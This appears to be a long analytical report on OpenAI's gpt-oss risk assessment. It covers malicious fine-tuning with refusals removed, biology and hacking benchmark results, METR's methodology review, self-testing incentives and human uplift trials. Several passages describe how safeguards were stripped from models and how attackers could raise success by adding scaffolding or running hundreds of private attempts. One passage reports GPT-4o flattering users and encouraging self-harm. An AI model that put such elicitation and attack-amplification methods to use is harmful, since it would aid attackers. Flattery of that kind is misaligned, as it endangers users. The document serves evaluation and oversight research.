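On Gryphon Free Response, every model that answered the questions scored at least three times as high as the human experts. By this test alone, all the open models would have passed expert level before gpt-oss came out. OpenAI's judgement that the tuned model was below High in biology therefore depends heavily on the model's weak troubleshooting scores. This is probably why the company kept ProtocolQA in its assessment when outside reviewers advised dropping it.

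The higher scores in the Gryphon result may reflect fuller answers more than better understanding. Rubrics tend to reward answers that mention many details, and language models write at length, as OpenAI had noticed in its GPT-4 trial. A long answer is not necessarily more useful to a beginner.

The troubleshooting tests are closer to laboratory work, but they supply much of what a user would first have to work out. Each TroubleshootingBench question includes a complete procedure, a list of equipment and materials, and an expert's description of what went wrong. Beginners may not know which details matter, or may not notice a mistake until several steps later, so the scores may overstate how much the model would help them. But users can also ask follow-up questions and report back, which a test with one short answer doesn't allow, so the model could be more helpful than its score suggests.

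False answers are a bigger problem for novices than for experts, who can often recognise them. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, the released gpt-oss-120b answered 17% correctly and 78% incorrectly without web access. OpenAI explains that smaller models have less factual knowledge and that browsing tends to reduce such errors. The model also cannot process photographs, so users have to describe a failed experiment in words.

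Human baselines do not solve this problem, because no one knows what score would indicate that a model is dangerous in a novice's hands. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes models passing expert performance on several biology tests within two years. SecureBio's 2026 announcement of a public dashboard of test results likewise reports that frontier models have passed the human-expert baselines and are still improving. Cai's team also validated AI-generated protocols in a laboratory, which is evidence that such protocols can work but not that a novice could carry them out.

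The scores also don't show how much harm a release would cause. In the 2025 version of the OpenAI paper, Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the version for a 2026 conference, they write that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The small differences in scores make this plausible, at least for a single release considered separately from earlier and later ones. But the study doesn't show whether seven more points on TroubleshootingBench would make a novice slightly or much more likely to succeed.

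A human trial could directly test OpenAI's question of whether gpt-oss adds to what other open models already offer. One group of novices would work on a harmless laboratory task with the tuned gpt-oss, and a control group would do the same task with DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, modified in the same way. Both groups would also have the internet. The difference between their results would estimate how much gpt-oss adds for a novice, though detecting a small difference would take far more participants than any of the early trials had.

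## The gpt-oss cybersecurity results

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-120b for hacking, using the same reinforcement-learning software as for biology, but the model hardly improved. Every version scored no higher than o3, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

### Challenges and simulated networks

Wallace and colleagues took public capture-the-flag challenges from competitions run by Google, New York University and others. An OpenAI security expert sorted them into high school, collegiate and professional skill levels. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges, made up of the high school and collegiate ones plus an unsorted group, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The training challenges covered codebreaking, finding weaknesses in programs, attacking websites and recovering hidden data. The researchers decided when to stop training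 by checking the model on Cybench, a separate public collection, which guards against a model that only memorises its training tasks.

The model worked in a terminal and could search the web, where players often publish their solutions after a competition. To prevent cheating, the researchers had o3 list every website with solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated the search a few times, and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page containing a challenge's hidden string and, for most challenges, any page containing its name, and they saw no cheating.

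Blocking websites doesn't remove what the model had already learned. The training data for gpt-oss runs to June 2024 and may include solutions to older challenges. Any such solutions would raise the scores, so they don't weaken a finding that the scores were low.

The harder test used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI rated four easy and one medium. The medium one imitates an online shop, where the model has to exploit several weaknesses and move from one machine to another. The easy ones require fewer linked steps or less expertise. All five are simpler than a real company's network.

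| Test | Use in the study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High school challenges | Training | Released gpt-oss did well; tuned version not scored |
| Collegiate challenges | Training | o3 first, released gpt-oss second; tuned version not scored |
| Professional challenges | Final test | Tuned gpt-oss slightly above the released version, 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks, no hints | Final test | 0% for every model |

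The tuned model's gain on the professional challenges was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In the model card, OpenAI calls the model's hacking performance comparable to o3's, while Wallace and colleagues emphasise that it was lower. Both descriptions are fair, because the gap was only three points on a noisy test.

A near tie with o3 is more reassuring in cybersecurity than in biology. Wallace and colleagues describe both o3 and the newer ChatGPT agent as well below the High threshold in cybersecurity, whereas OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

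The zero scores on the simulated networks are strong evidence that the model cannot succeed reliably, but weaker evidence that it never succeeds. OpenAI ran 30 tries per test. If that means 30 for each network, a model with a 5% chance of success per try on one of them would still fail all 30 about one time in five. With 12 tries, the same model would succeed at least once nearly half the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for failure on all five networks.

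### Why the training added so little

Removing refusals and adding browsing had produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so refusals were not hiding any ability that the training could uncover. The tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, according to a language model that classified the transcripts, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

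Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from weaknesses in general agentic skill, the ability to carry out a long task through many actions, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, waited for slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and dropped promising approaches too early. Sometimes it gave up and guessed the answer. In the simulated networks, it made too little use of the hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this skill, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

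This explanation is plausible, but it also suggests how an attacker could get more out of the model. Better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and tracks its work, can make up for some weaknesses of this kind. It could stop a slow command or remind the model of an approach it had abandoned. OpenAI's scaffolding was little more than a terminal and a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it was simple and cite earlier studies in which performance improved with more elaborate scaffolding that tracks progress and hands parts of the task to other agents.

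The researchers also tried two other ways to raise the score. In one, the model proposed several next commands at each step and chose the best. In the other, they trained it on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3, including a version of those attempts that gpt-oss had reworded. Neither added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) is broader. It measures how much five methods improve an open-weight Alibaba model combined with existing hacking scaffolding. A developer could run the same kind of study before releasing a model.

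Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag assessments rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Both models are closed, and nobody has shown that further training could bring gpt-oss to the same level. But the increase makes it risky to assume that attackers will be limited to August 2025 capabilities for long. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, which measures whether models can exploit real flaws in web applications, and had the outside company Irregular run further tests.

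### What 367 tries would achieve

OpenAI reported its capture-the-flag scores as pass@12. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The number of tries makes a large difference:

| Success rate per try | Solved within 12 tries | Solved within 367 tries |
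|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 11% | 97.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 31% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column uses 367 because Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need that many tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. Their estimate comes from fitting a curve to the scores for smaller numbers of tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is a single success rate for the whole set. The exponent *α* accounts for tries not being independent, since a model that has failed once will often fail again in the same way. When *α* is below 1, each further try adds less than it would if the tries were independent (*α* = 1). For example, if the success rate on a single try is 7%, the model would reach 75% after about 19 tries with *α* = 1, but would need about 365 with *α* = 0.5. Wallace and colleagues did not publish the values behind their own curve.

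They call the estimate naive, and it is rough. According to the model card, OpenAI ran 16 tries at each challenge. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 tries, and one that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 98% chance. Either result would usually look the same as that of a model that can never solve the task. If the curve rests on these 16 tries, the data are barely enough to tell which unsolved tasks more tries would solve.

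The target is also unclear, since it is 50% in the graph's caption but 75% in the text. On the fitted curve, reaching 50% would take at most half as many tries as reaching 75%, or about 184.

Hundreds of tries are practical for an attacker who can work in private. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a well-resourced group searching open-source software for flaws. Such a group can run the software on its own computers, have the model attack it repeatedly, and keep only the attack that works. Cost would be a minor obstacle, since 367 tries would cost $734 if each occupied a rented chip for an hour at $2.

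Against a live system, failed attempts can trigger alarms, lock accounts or lead the defenders to fix the weakness. Wallace and colleagues therefore expect that needing so many tries will deter attackers who want to stay hidden. It would deter them less if they could first practise on a copy of the target's software.

### The error bars

Wallace and colleagues label the error bars on their cybersecurity scores as 95% confidence intervals, but according to a footnote, the bars run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, true 95% intervals would be about a fifth wider. The tuned model's small gain was already within the narrower bars, so it would be within the wider ones too.

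The footnote also explains that the researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the model's tries at each challenge, putting each try back before the next draw, and recomputing pass@12. This can lower the intervals. If one of 16 tries at a challenge succeeded, 12 different tries chosen at random would include that success 75% of the time, but 12 draws with replacement would include it only 54% of the time. The researchers warn that their method can produce skewed intervals.

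They drew new samples of tries, not of challenges, so the bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of challenges.

### No open rivals and no human players

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with the open models it had used in biology. Wallace and colleagues explain that even the most capable released models were still well below High in this domain. That is a good reason to assess absolute risk by comparison with o3, but the comparison does not measure marginal risk.

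The researchers nevertheless conclude that the release adds little marginal risk, partly because of how gpt-oss compares with existing open models, but their evidence for that comparison covers only biology. Even without retraining DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, they could have tested those models on the same professional challenges with the same terminal. The simulated networks would have been less useful for ranking the models, because gpt-oss scored zero on them and no model could have scored lower.

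Limited evidence suggests that gpt-oss may have been ahead of other open-weight models. AISI found in internal tests in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months, a gap that has since narrowed. The tuned gpt-oss came within three points of o3 on the professional challenges less than four months after o3's launch in April 2025. But AISI used different tests and may have counted gpt-oss among the open models, so these results can't replace a direct comparison.

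OpenAI also had no human baseline in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges, but they did not test this. In a caption, they describe 50% as "professional human level performance", but without human scores this is an assumption. Public competitions are one way to get human scores. Anthropic has entered its Claude models in several, where it can compare their results with those of students and security professionals.

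### A model alone and a person with a model

Meta's 62-person trial tested people with an assistant, whereas OpenAI's tests had the model work alone. Wallace and colleagues tried to build an autonomous attacker rather than a coding assistant because they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who automate their operations. But a low score for a model working alone does not limit how much it could help a person. A human partner could easily correct many of the failures Wallace and colleagues describe, for example by cancelling a slow command or telling the model to return to an approach it had dropped. A hacker might also need help with only one step, which a model may manage even if it can't finish the whole attack.

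The tests with hints come closest to such a partnership. OpenAI gave the model a rough plan for attacking the network, as an experienced hacker might before leaving it to work out the commands. OpenAI's two documents conflict on the results. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% on the networks "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with hints. In the model card, OpenAI reports that no model solved any network "unaided or with hints". If Wallace and colleagues are right, the models could carry out at least some attacks that a person had planned.

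## Outside review of developers that test their own releases

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its malicious fine-tuning method: METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has co-written several studies of AI agents that exploit software flaws. METR published an account of its review in October 2025, about two months after the release. OpenAI changed some of its tests on METR's advice, but METR could not find out what scores would have led OpenAI to rate the model High.

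### A review of the method

OpenAI limited what the reviewers could propose. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if it would improve elicitation or add a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That is enough time to add a benchmark or some training data, but not to recruit novices for a human uplift trial, run it and score the results, so the time limit ruled out the kind of evidence that the gpt-oss study most lacked.

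OpenAI first showed the reviewers its method applied to a different model, o4-mini. It gave them an early draft of the paper with preliminary results, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the modified o4-mini's tests. They then had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it later ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b. The reviewers therefore had more influence than they would have had over a finished study, but METR had to judge the outcome from the published paper and from what OpenAI told it.

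METR examined how OpenAI tested the model. It notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls this kind of work a "methodology review". METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. In the model card, OpenAI writes that it engaged the experts "to independently review and validate" its method. Some readers will take this as agreement that gpt-oss was below High, but METR gives no opinion on that. SecureBio went further and tested the tuned model before the release, although the public summary of its longer tasks comes from OpenAI.

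### What OpenAI changed

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran all models |
| Train the model on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Plot how biology and hacking scores change with more computing power per task | Published plots for one biology test and for the hacking challenges |
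| State the assumed attacker's money, skills and data | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported scores for the non-refusing version |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

METR paid so much attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so a model's ProtocolQA score could decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. Correcting the faulty version of the test favoured OpenAI by lowering the scores and making the models look less dangerous, but the extra training data could only help the modified gpt-oss score higher.

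The model card describes changes OpenAI made in response to advice from all three reviewers. OpenAI replaced an out-of-date virology test with the current version, tried stronger scaffolding in its hacking tests and explained more clearly how it had calculated the expert baselines. It also added TroubleshootingBench, a second test of faulty procedures, with answers that are not online. The advice improved the part of the biology study that the verdict depended on most.

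OpenAI declined half of the recommendations it received. It gave METR its reasons for the METR proposals it declined, but in the model card it explains only three refusals, all of recommendations that reviewers had labelled urgent.

One reviewer wanted every test to let the model produce several answers and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain from it. That expectation is reasonable for hacking, where the gain was small, but OpenAI published no such result for laboratory troubleshooting.

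Another recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal no other test did. Removing it would also have left the new TroubleshootingBench as the only test on which every model clearly fell short of the experts.

The remaining recommendation that OpenAI declined concerned attackers who might use a strong closed model for most of a project and turn to gpt-oss only where the closed model refuses. A reviewer proposed estimating how much this would help them by scoring the closed model's refusals as zero, then replacing them with a non-refusing model's answers. OpenAI answered that the calculation would reveal little, because nearly all of its test questions are harmless and closed models rarely refuse them. That is correct, but it points to a weakness of harmless proxies,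 which leave out the requests for which an attacker would most need a model that never refuses.

### Nine recommendations or eight

METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own table gives a different total. It counts 5 of 7 recommendations on elicitation as implemented, 2 of 6 on additional tests, 1 of 3 requests for other information, and not the single proposal about safeguards:

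5 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 8

The difference between METR's count of 8 and OpenAI's 9 is most likely due to the item on criteria for High. OpenAI includes it in the model card's list of implemented recommendations, writing that "we clarified the preparedness criteria". METR classifies it as only partially addressed and leaves it out of its total.

The model card reports 22 recommendations from all reviewers together, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. METR may have taken that 9 for a count of its own recommendations, but this is an inference, because the model card has no separate total for METR. The combined figures also don't quite fit METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent, the other two reviewers made five. Even if all five were urgent, there would be only 11 urgent recommendations, one fewer than OpenAI counted. A list showing who made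 each recommendation, and how urgent they considered it, would resolve this.

### The unpublished criteria for High

METR's main remaining concern, which also explains the difference, is that OpenAI has not published how it decides which scores would indicate High. OpenAI has to make that decision because none of its gpt-oss tests directly measured how much the model helps novices. It told METR that the decision is "a holistic process" that also weighs the ways an attack could happen and the available safeguards.

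METR raised the matter again after it saw the published paper. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means writing down what result will count as a pass or a fail before seeing any results. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it chose them, or how and when it registered them.

The published scores show how much depends on the missing rule. The model card covers five biology tests. The tuned gpt-oss and o3 both beat the human baseline on Gryphon Free Response and on a virology test, and both fell short on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On the Tacit Knowledge test, both beat the expert at the 80th percentile but not the experts' consensus. The rules in this table are hypothetical:

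| Possible rule for High | Verdict on both models |
|---|---|
| Beat the experts on every test | Below High |
| Beat them on most tests, using the consensus for Tacit Knowledge | Below High |
| Beat them on most tests, using the 80th-percentile expert for Tacit Knowledge | High |
| Beat them on at least one test | High |

Under a majority rule, changing one baseline on one test would reverse the result. The same change would do the same for o3, so comparing gpt-oss with o3 does not avoid the problem.

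OpenAI has a good argument against applying any such rule mechanically. Its tests are proxies, and one of them, ProtocolQA, turned out to contain errors that inflated the scores. A company that had committed to a fixed score threshold on the faulty version might have given a model the wrong rating. The Preparedness Framework therefore leaves the decision to judgement.

If the final decision rests on judgement, it is unclear what the pre-registered thresholds are for. Perhaps crossing one leads to a closer examination, after which the Safety Advisory Group decides. In that case, publishing the thresholds would let readers see when the company's leaders had overruled one and ask why, but it would not bind the company.

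Security isn't a convincing reason to keep pass marks secret either, because knowing that the pass mark on a laboratory quiz is 50% doesn't help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI has already published one such figure, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which it calls an "indicative threshold".

METR says in a footnote that a developer would ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. It acknowledges that this is difficult when a developer adds new benchmarks. In the gpt-oss study, for example, TroubleshootingBench was new, so OpenAI could have set a threshold for it only shortly before the results came in. As a practical compromise, METR suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they share each update with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses it.

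### OpenAI's approval of the text

METR states at the top of the page that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. OpenAI asked for one material change. METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when discussing the criteria for High, and OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the reference. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

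Keeping drafts confidential is common, and authors might share less with reviewers if they expected every early version to become public. But the cut affected the issue on which METR and OpenAI disagreed, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's description of its criteria became clearer or vaguer between the draft and the paper. The list of requested edits also does not show whether METR softened anything in advance because it knew OpenAI had to approve the text.

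METR was still more open about these conditions than most auditors. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports leave out the auditors' background, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. METR lists the material it received, the limits on its task and the edit it accepted, so readers can decide how far to discount its account.

The study by Wallace and colleagues also went through academic peer review, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it as a poster for 2026. Acceptance is some evidence that the method makes sense to specialists. The review could not affect the release, which had already happened.

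### Why a developer's own result counts for less

METR's difficulties are an instance of a broader objection to developers that test their own models:

1. The developer gains from releasing the model.
2. The developer chooses the tests, the comparison models and the thresholds.
3. The developer decides what to publish.
4. A reassuring result from the developer is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from someone without this interest and control.

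A developer's reassuring report can be weaker evidence of safety than an independent tester's, even if no one is dishonest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a safe model receives a reassuring report 95% of the time. If an independent tester would also give reassuring reports on 20% of dangerous models, such a report lowers the chance of danger to 2.3%. If a developer's favourable choices raise that 20% to 50%, a reassuring report still lowers the chance of danger, but only to 5.5%.

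A worrying test result is a bigger obstacle to releasing an open-weight model than a closed one. OpenAI could launch ChatGPT agent despite treating it as High, but the same rating would in practice have blocked the release of gpt-oss. Ho and Berg describe an incentive for developers to test or report too little, and this difference strengthens it for developers of open-weight models.

Developers also have an incentive in the other direction, because a company whose model helped someone carry out an attack would suffer for it and could never withdraw the weights. But that harm is uncertain and would come later, while the benefits of a launch are immediate. The harm might also be hard to trace, because attackers can run the model on their own machines.

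A developer's test set-up can greatly affect the result, as Meta's earlier hacking benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, shows. Meta's models scored poorly, and the company concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* recounts that other researchers then let a model reason step by step and use tools, which raised the score on one of the tests from 5% to 100%. Once the low score supported its conclusion, Meta had little reason to look for a stronger set-up, though nothing suggests that it chose the weaker one to get a low score.

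The number of tests can also affect a verdict. If High required a model to beat experts on every test, each added test would make High harder to reach. A model exactly as good as the experts would have an even chance of beating them on any one test, so if the results were independent, it would reach High one time in 16 with four tests and one time in 32 with five. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench during the gpt-oss study while following outside advice to check ProtocolQA, so the addition is no sign of manipulation. Without a published rule, however, readers cannot know how the extra test affected the verdict.

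Developers also rarely run one another's private tests. Ho and Berg note that nobody outside the companies knows how well OpenAI's o4-mini would do in the bioweapons acquisition trial that Anthropic uses for its own models. A model can therefore look safe on its developer's tests without ever being run on a rival's.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by the review group AI Lab Watch, argues that companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety, and that they share too little for outsiders to judge how well they brought out a model's abilities. OpenAI's later study of gpt-oss addresses part of this criticism by describing the training and listing many limitations, but it doesn't explain why the scores support the conclusion "below High". The criticism applies much more to Meta's chemical and biological trial,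 for which Meta published its conclusion without any scores.

Critics can examine only what companies publish. When Ho and Berg compared eight companies, they found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. The last three publish open weights. If publishing a flawed study brings a company more criticism than publishing none, other companies may decide not to publish.

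### What developers can reply

Developers can answer that only they can do this work before a release, because only they have the weights needed to make a non-refusing version, and few outsiders could match OpenAI's training software. Ho and Berg add that outside testers often do not get the latest models before release, and that companies find in-house testing simpler than coordinating with others.

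This shows that the developer has to take part, but not that it must also set the thresholds and write the conclusion. OpenAI trained the modified gpt-oss, and SecureBio then tested it. A company could divide the whole assessment the same way, by producing the most dangerous version of its model that it can and giving an outside group secure access to it. Coordination takes time, which is an obstacle in the last weeks before a launch, but OpenAI announced its open model more than four months ahead.

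Another reply is that some of the published findings were unflattering, and a company interested only in looking good would have left them out. Wallace and colleagues reported that gpt-oss led in laboratory troubleshooting, and conceded that they had underestimated its open rivals and that using less biology data had not noticeably helped. They also warned that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

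That is a fair defence against the charge of crude suppression. It is weaker against the argument about selection, because none of these admissions changed the verdict, and being open about some results doesn't show whether the company withheld others. An unflattering result can also be less useful when details are missing. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast OpenAI's experience with other studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They want to know why the results differ, but find precise comparisons difficult, partly because model cards often don't give the amount of data removed.

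The best reply to concerns about self-testing is that anyone can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model once the weights are public, whereas checking claims about a closed model requires the company's cooperation. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage and point to independent safety research on DeepSeek R1 after its release. Developers may also be less likely to make false claims about open models because such claims are easier to expose.

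Outside review comes after the developer has decided to release the model. When OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. If outsiders had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, the copies already downloaded would have kept working.

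Outsiders also cannot repeat the whole gpt-oss study, because the modified weights and some of the tests and training data are private. A university group would need expensive computing to redo the malicious fine-tuning, and would have to build a dangerous model itself. Repeating Meta's human trials would require new participants, although the original Llama 3 weights are still available.

### Which remedy answers which objection

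Critics and reviewers have proposed several ways to make these studies more trustworthy. Each deals with a different part of the objection:

| Remedy | Developer's gain from release | Developer's choice of tests and thresholds | Developer's choice of what to publish | In time to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-registration | Remains | Prevents changes after the results | Makes missing results visible | Yes |
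| Outside replication | Removed | Removed | Removed | Usually not |
| Government testing before release | Removed | Removed if the agency designs the tests | Passes to the agency | Yes, if the developer gives access |
| Published data | Remains | Lets readers apply other thresholds | Removed for the data published | Only if it comes before the release |

Pre-registration is the easiest of these measures to adopt. It would have resolved METR's main question and required Meta to state in advance how large an uplift it considered harmless. A developer could still choose a lenient threshold, but if the threshold is public, others can object to it. The private pre-registration that OpenAI describes is much less useful, because nobody outside the company can confirm that the threshold was set before the results were known. A company that insists on secrecy could deposit a dated copy with a reviewer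 such as METR, which could later confirm that nothing had changed.

When developers publish their test data, they still control the tests, but readers can question the analysis. More complete publication allows more scrutiny. Hariharan and colleagues could examine Meta's insecure-code tests because Meta had released them, but nobody could do the same for its human trials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent reports with the STREAM standard, recommends more transparency where reporting is still limited, partly so that third parties can examine the methods.

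Replication does the most to remove the developer's influence, but for open weights it usually comes too late to prevent harm from the model it examines. It is mainly useful for the next release decision. If outsiders showed that a patient attacker could get far more from gpt-oss than OpenAI had managed, OpenAI's assessment of a later open model would deserve less trust. A developer can also give selected groups early access, which turns replication into outside testing before release.

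Government testing can provide outside review by staff who gain nothing from the launch. Ho and Berg suggest placing more trust in tests by AISI, SecureBio, RAND and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation than in those of the companies. But government testers need the developer's cooperation to get a model early, and they may publish little. Some of the third-party evaluations that Ho and Berg cite don't name the models. A government may also not be neutral if it wants its own country's AI industry to win.

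None of these remedies strengthens a weak test. RAND's 2024 trial was also small, even though RAND had no model of its own to release. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warns policymakers against requiring tests that lack methodological rigour.

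## What later human trials say about the early null findings

Three later trials gave people models newer than Llama 3 and compared their performance with that of control groups that had only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a test of attack planning. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer biology questions and solve problems on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

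| Trial | Participants | Models | Open weights? | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's attack plans, 2024 | Number not published | Llama 3 70B and 405B | Yes | No significant difference |
| Anthropic's acquisition plans, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Claude 4 models | No | Much higher scores |
| Questions and computer tasks, 2026 | 57 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | None of those named | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
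| Laboratory work, 2026 | 153 | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | No | 5.2% finished the main tasks, against 6.6% without |

Meta's null finding on written plans is a poor guide to newer models. Whether models help novices in a laboratory is much less clear.

### Written plans with a newer model

Anthropic's trial is the most similar to Meta's. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, reports that each group had 8 to 10 contracted participants and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

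Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Better models may explain the contrast with Meta's result, but Anthropic's participants also had more time and used a model without safeguards. It is unclear whether the model in Meta's study had safeguards. Still, Opus 4 helped more than the other Claude 4 models on the same kind of task, which suggests that the model itself mattered.

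Small trials that find a difference tend to overstate it, because with so few participants a true effect often stands out only when chance enlarges it. The direction of Anthropic's result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. The company also had little to gain from exaggerating, since it put stricter protections on Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

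### Questions that a model can answer by itself

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI or SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one long task, either with or without models. The study used eight sets of tasks, the longest of which took up to 13 hours.

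The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of accuracies:

odds = share correct / share incorrect

Novices without a model were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which fits the reported "over 17%". Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large gain.

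The low starting point makes the ratio look more dramatic. Several of the tests require picking every true statement from a list of four to ten. With a list of four, someone tossing a coin for each statement would get the whole answer right one time in 16, or 6%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, so searching for up to an hour and a half had helped them little. Novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

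The only task set without a gain was a long virology exercise. The control group scored 58% and the group with models 53%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both groups had received the scientific paper behind the exercise, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage, because finding the paper would otherwise have been much of the work. If so, a model's benefit depends heavily on what the control group already has. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions from the version for human participants, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

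Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. If closed models are that easy to use for such work, an open-weight model adds less. But the figure comes from software that classified participants' written comments, and the same software recorded model refusals for 22% of the control group, who had no model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

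Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or were short. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, but even those without a model did surprisingly well at the basic procedures, which left little room for improvement.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025.

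Participants had five tasks, which together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions and no help from staff. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The published differences and ratios imply these success rates:

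| Task | Internet only | With models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

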